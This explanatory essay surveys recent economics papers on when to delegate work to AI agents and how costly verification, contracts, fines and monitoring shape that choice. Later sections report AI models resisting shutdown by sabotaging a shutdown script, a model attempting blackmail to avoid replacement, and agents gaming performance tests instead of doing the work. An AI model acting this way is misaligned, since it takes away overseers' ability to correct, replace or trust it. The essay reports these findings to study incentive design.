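Outside assessment can also improve the company's own checks before the assessor has read anything. While gathering files to share with METR, Anthropic found the transcripts that had been missing from its July search, and these led it to the January incident.

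## Deciding what to delegate to AI when checking is costly

An analyst who has to produce a market report can write it alone, check a draft written by an AI agent, or send off the agent's draft unchecked. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) works out which option is best for the worker and whether the employer would agree.

Let h be the probability that the analyst writes a good report, and p the probability that the agent does. V is how much more a good report is worth to the analyst than a bad one, and e is the analyst's effort to write a report. A check costs c and finds a fraction d of the agent's bad reports, which the analyst then rewrites from scratch.

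| Option | Average value to the analyst |
|---|---|
| **Write the report** | hV − e |
| **Delegate without a check** | pV |
| **Delegate and check** | pV − c + (1 − p)d(hV − e) |

A check is therefore worth making if c is less than (1 − p)d(hV − e). If the agent's error rate falls from 35% to 5%, the same check is worth a seventh as much. People who check less as their agent improves may simply be responding to this drop in value. The formula assumes that the analyst knows p and that a check never rejects a good report.

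### Small differences in skill

In the paper's main example, converted to pounds, the analyst gets 75% of reports right and the agent 65%. A good report earns the analyst £80 and a bad one costs £60, so the difference between them, V, is £140. The effort of writing a report costs the analyst £12. Writing the report is worth £93 more on average than getting a bad one, and delegating without a check is worth £91 more.

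The analyst can choose how thoroughly to check, but each extra pound of effort finds fewer errors than the last. Suppose two analysts differ only in how well they check. With £6.25 of effort, the first finds 25.2% of the bad reports and the second finds 25.9%. Delegating with a check is worth £92.97 to the first analyst and £93.19 to the second, so the first writes every report and the second delegates every report.

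So a difference of less than one percentage point in checking skill moves the share of delegated work from zero to 100%. The change is abrupt because the reports are all alike, so if one is worth delegating, they all are. When Huang and colleagues added a cost that rises with the share of work delegated, the change became gradual.

The employer has more at stake. Suppose a good report is worth £140 to the employer and a bad one costs £120. The employer also bears 30% of the cost of the analyst's effort, for example through higher pay. All values in the next table are relative to a bad report.

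| | Good reports | Value to the analyst | Value to the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First analyst (writes)** | 75% | £93.00 | £191.40 |
| **Second analyst (delegates and checks)** | 71.8% | £93.19 | £184.50 |

The second analyst gains 19p by delegating and the employer loses £6.90, even though nobody has made a mistake or broken a rule. The employer gains from delegation only if the analyst finds at least 37% of the bad reports, but the analyst delegates if they find about 25% or more.

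A better agent can make this worse. Suppose the agent's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, and a third analyst can't find errors. That analyst used to write the reports, but now delegates them without checking, because doing so is now worth £98 to them. The share of good reports falls from 75% to 70%, and the employer's value falls to £182. If the analyst wrongly believed the agent had improved, the employer would get £169.

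If the employer can see how much effort goes into checks, it could reward them by refunding, say, 20% of their cost. The second analyst then checks more thoroughly and finds 34% of the bad reports, which cuts the employer's loss from £6.90 to £4.34, including the refund. But the refund also leads an analyst who is slightly worse at checking than the first one to start delegating, which costs the employer £6.64 a report. The refund therefore helps only with analysts who would have delegated anyway. Training analysts to check better has a similar problem, because an analyst who improves from 25% to 30% starts to delegate before the employer benefits.

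Huang and colleagues also show how to estimate these quantities from records of clinicians reading chest X-rays. In one example, a clinician working alone got all 14 diagnoses right in 17 of 38 cases. The AI alone did so in 14 cases, and the clinician using the AI did so in 15 while taking about a third less time. Under their model, these results imply that the clinician noticed only about 9% of the AI's errors and corrected fewer than half of those. However, a difference of two cases isn't evidence that AI made this clinician worse.

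### When the contractor chooses the model

People also buy AI work from contractors, who choose which model to run and for how long. A client who pays for computing time gives the contractor a reason to use too much of it, or to run a cheap model and bill for an expensive one. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) studies a client who instead pays a share α of the result's value.

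The contractor pays for each token, a word or piece of a word that the model processes. The first tokens improve the result most. With x tokens, the work is worth

M(1 − e^(−kx))

where M is the most the model could achieve, k is how quickly it gets there, and e is here the mathematical constant. Let τ be the price of a token divided by Mk. A contractor who gets a share smaller than τ spends nothing, because even the first token would cost more than it earns. With a larger share, the contractor stops when the work is worth M(1 − τ/α).

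The client keeps (1 − α)M(1 − τ/α). This is highest when α = √τ, and the client then keeps M(1 − √τ)². Someone has to measure the result before the client can pay a share of it. If the client does this for every job, hiring the contractor is worthwhile only if

c ≤ M(1 − √τ)²

Suppose M is £100 and τ is 0.04. The client offers 20%, gets work worth £80 and keeps £64, so the contract isn't worthwhile if a check costs more than £64. With a more expensive model, for which τ is 0.25, the client has to offer 50%, gets work worth £50 and keeps £25, so a check can cost no more than £25.

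Below this threshold, c doesn't affect the share the client offers. In the earlier wage example, a higher c raised the contractor's pay because the landlord then checked less often. Sreenivas and Larson's client checks every job. Random checks, which they leave for future work, would probably make some of the excluded tasks worth delegating.

The contractor's hidden choice of model lowers the threshold further. Sreenivas and Larson measured two small open models on a set of maths problems. Given enough tokens, one could solve 50% and the other 82%. Suppose each percentage point is worth £1 to the client, and the better model costs four times as much per token. If the client could insist on the better model, the client would do best by giving the contractor a 23% share, and would keep £49. But a contractor who is free to choose makes more money with the weaker model at that share, and switches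 to the better one only when the share reaches 37%, which leaves the client with about £45.

In a simulation, a learning program in the contractor's role switched at 41% without being given the formula. So the theory predicts fairly well what a profit-seeking contractor would do with these models. But it applies only to work the client can score, and many clients can't tell whether a legal opinion is 80% or 90% right.

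### Can firms check too much?

An employer or client can usually ignore how its own checks affect the rest of the economy. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) examines what happens when many firms check at once.

In the model, each firm gives an AI agent some computing capacity. The agent uses part of it for work and diverts the rest to a task that only improves its score, such as passing a performance test without delivering the software the firm needs. The agent acts as if it valued both the firm's profit and the score. The firm's owner knows this but can't directly control how the agent uses the capacity. The owner can pay for checks, such as hidden tests, that make it harder to earn the score without doing the work.

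Firms can buy too many checks on their AI agents. If one firm checks more, its agent does more useful work and the wages it pays its human staff stay the same. If every firm checks more, they all want more staff to work with the extra AI output, and wages rise. Useful AI work then becomes less profitable, so the agents divert some of their capacity back to raising the score. Each firm overlooks this effect and overestimates what its checks will achieve. If diversion harmed nobody outside the firm, a little less checking by all firms would leave people slightly better off.

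But diversion can harm others, for example if an agent disrupts a service that many firms use. Each firm's checks therefore protect everyone else too, and the firm isn't paid for that protection. This benefit may or may not outweigh the effect on wages. Pinter's result is clearer when firms move a little of their spending from AI capacity to checks. They have less capacity but use it better, so useful output stays about the same while the shared risk falls. This makes people better off even when adding checks without cutting capacity would not.

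The wage effect matters only if AI agents respond to their firm's profit, which Pinter assumes. If an agent pursued only its score, it would divert the same amount at any wage, and the argument that firms might check too much would fail.

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) think that firms will check too little, because other firms can use the tools and knowledge that checks produce, and because a firm often bears only part of the harm its agents do. Suppose a check costs £50 and prevents £200 of harm on average. A firm liable for 20% of the harm would save only £40, so it would skip the check. If the law made it pay for more than 25%, the check would save it money. This doesn't contradict Pinter's paper, because each paper leaves out an effect that the other includes. Pinter's model also favours more checks when the harm to outsiders is large.

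### Will people be able to check enough?

Catalini and colleagues also predict that the shortage of checks will get worse. They compare two costs for every task in the economy. The cost to automate a task falls as computing power and available knowledge grow, and doubling computing power halves it. The cost to verify it is

c = w × t / S

where w is the checker's wage, t is the time it takes for the result to show whether the work was good, and S is the checker's experience. The time t ranges from milliseconds for code that won't compile to years for an investment in a start-up. Experience helps because an expert can often foresee how something will turn out. But it also raises the wage. If a junior on £40 an hour needs three hours for a check and an expert on £150 needs one, the expert is faster but costs £30 more.

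Firms automate a task when a machine can do it for less than a person's wage. They check the work only if checking costs no more than they are willing to spend. The *measurability gap* is the share of tasks that machines can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. Suppose the first share rises from 30% to 80% while the second stays at 50%. The gap goes from −20 to +30 percentage points, and at least 30% of all tasks are then cheap to automate but too expensive to check. Catalini and colleagues expect competition to push firms into automating many of these anyway. Even a negative gap doesn't guarantee safety, because the tasks that people can afford to check may not be the ones that machines do.

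They also expect the supply of good checkers to shrink. Junior staff learn to judge work by doing it, but firms are giving the simplest work to machines. Experts who correct an AI system's output also produce the data that developers need to automate those experts' jobs.

The prediction depends on the premise that human capacity limits how much can be verified. But computers already check proofs and run tests, and AI monitors have reviewed millions of transcripts, more than any group of people could have read. If this continues, c could fall along with the cost to automate.

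According to the paper, some checks are easy, such as those of mathematical proofs. But once a machine can measure something, such as whether a program passes a test, the paper's model counts the check as part of doing the work. "Verification" then means only what machines can't yet check, so no advance in automated checking could disprove the premise. The theory alone can't show how much work still needs human judgement or whether that amount is growing, but researchers could measure both.

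Catalini and colleagues' more substantial reply is that when AI systems check each other, a checker will approve exactly the errors that matter if it has the same blind spots as the agent. The share of work that counts as verified stays high, and people relax while the real risk grows. The comparison of more than 350 models gives this some support, since it found that AI models tend to share errors.

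But a checker weakened by shared errors is still useful. Suppose an expert has time to read one report in ten and finds 90% of the bad ones among those. The expert catches 9% of all bad reports. An AI reviewer that reads every report and finds only 40% of the bad ones catches more than four times as many. The employer still shouldn't assume that the reports the AI reviewer doesn't flag are sound, and would do best to have the expert focus on the kinds of error it tends to miss.

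### Which incentives still work

Fines, wages and bonuses influence people and companies. An analyst responds to a bonus, a contractor to a share of the result, and a developer to the prospect of paying damages. The theory applies to them much as it does to a builder, with the same limits, since a vendor can also close and reopen under another name.

A fine doesn't affect the model itself in the same way, because the model has no savings to lose and whether it avoids penalties depends on how its developer trained it. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores the model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose cheating adds g to the score, checks happen with probability q, and a check that finds cheating subtracts F. Training then encourages cheating whenever g is larger than qF, as in the inspection game. But after training ends,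 a larger F changes nothing unless the model has learned to respond to the threat of a penalty.

This limits what random checks can achieve with an AI agent. A landlord who checks one house in ten can get good work in all ten, because the contractor doesn't want to lose £5,000. A user who checks one in ten of an agent's reports and fixes the bad ones leaves the other nine as likely to be wrong as before. But the sample does help the user estimate p, and so decide whether to delegate at all.

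Plain instructions sometimes work better on a model than the theory suggests. Catalini and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged, in 79 of 100 runs, a script that would have shut it down. When the instructions told it to allow the shutdown, this fell to 7 in 100. A worker who cared only about pay would have ignored a request with no penalty behind it. Other models complied less often, and Grok 4 still resisted in more than 70% of tests when the instructions were stricter. Users therefore can't rely on instructions without testing them on the model they are using.

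Dismissal, the main threat in efficiency wage theory, might even backfire with an AI. In a simulated company, Anthropic let Claude Opus 4 discover that it was about to be replaced and that the engineer responsible had an embarrassing secret. The model attempted blackmail in at least 84% of runs. The test left it no milder way to avoid replacement, so the figure is weak evidence of how often an agent would do this in ordinary work. But the result is a reason not to assume that the threat of replacement will make a model more careful.

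Researchers disagree about how much of the theory to keep. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt argues that the usual remedies of agency law and economics (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) may not work on AI agents, because people can't interpret the agents' decisions and the agents act too fast and on too large a scale. Kolt still finds the theory useful for identifying the problems, but wants new technical and legal systems to deal with them.

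Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, are more optimistic about the remedies. They argue that systems in which one AI agent divides a task among others have both features of a principal-agent problem. Information is hidden, because each agent has read things that the supervising agent hasn't, a model's behavior is hard to predict from its parameters, and an agent's explanation may leave out part of its reasoning. Agents can also pursue goals other than the ones they were given. The paper therefore recommends tools that economists developed for people, such as closer monitoring and payment by results to deal with hidden actions, and better screening to detect hidden aims.

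In their example, a mine owner can't see whether a miner works hard, so the owner pays a $100 bonus when the miner finds a lot of gold. This works because the miner wants the money. Using the same scheme on an AI agent is harder, because someone would have to know what the agent pursues and be able to give or withhold it.

Rauba and colleagues also distinguish rules that change payoffs from rules that limit what can happen, which helps to narrow the disagreement. A bonus changes payoffs, so its effect depends on what the agent wants, but a spending limit works whatever the agent wants, as long as the agent can't get around it. The user can set the limit at the price above which checking a purchase is worthwhile. Suppose a check takes £5 of the user's time, and a bad purchase loses the whole price. Checking a £100 purchase is worthwhile only if more than one in 20 would be bad, but for a £1,000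 purchase the threshold is one in 200.
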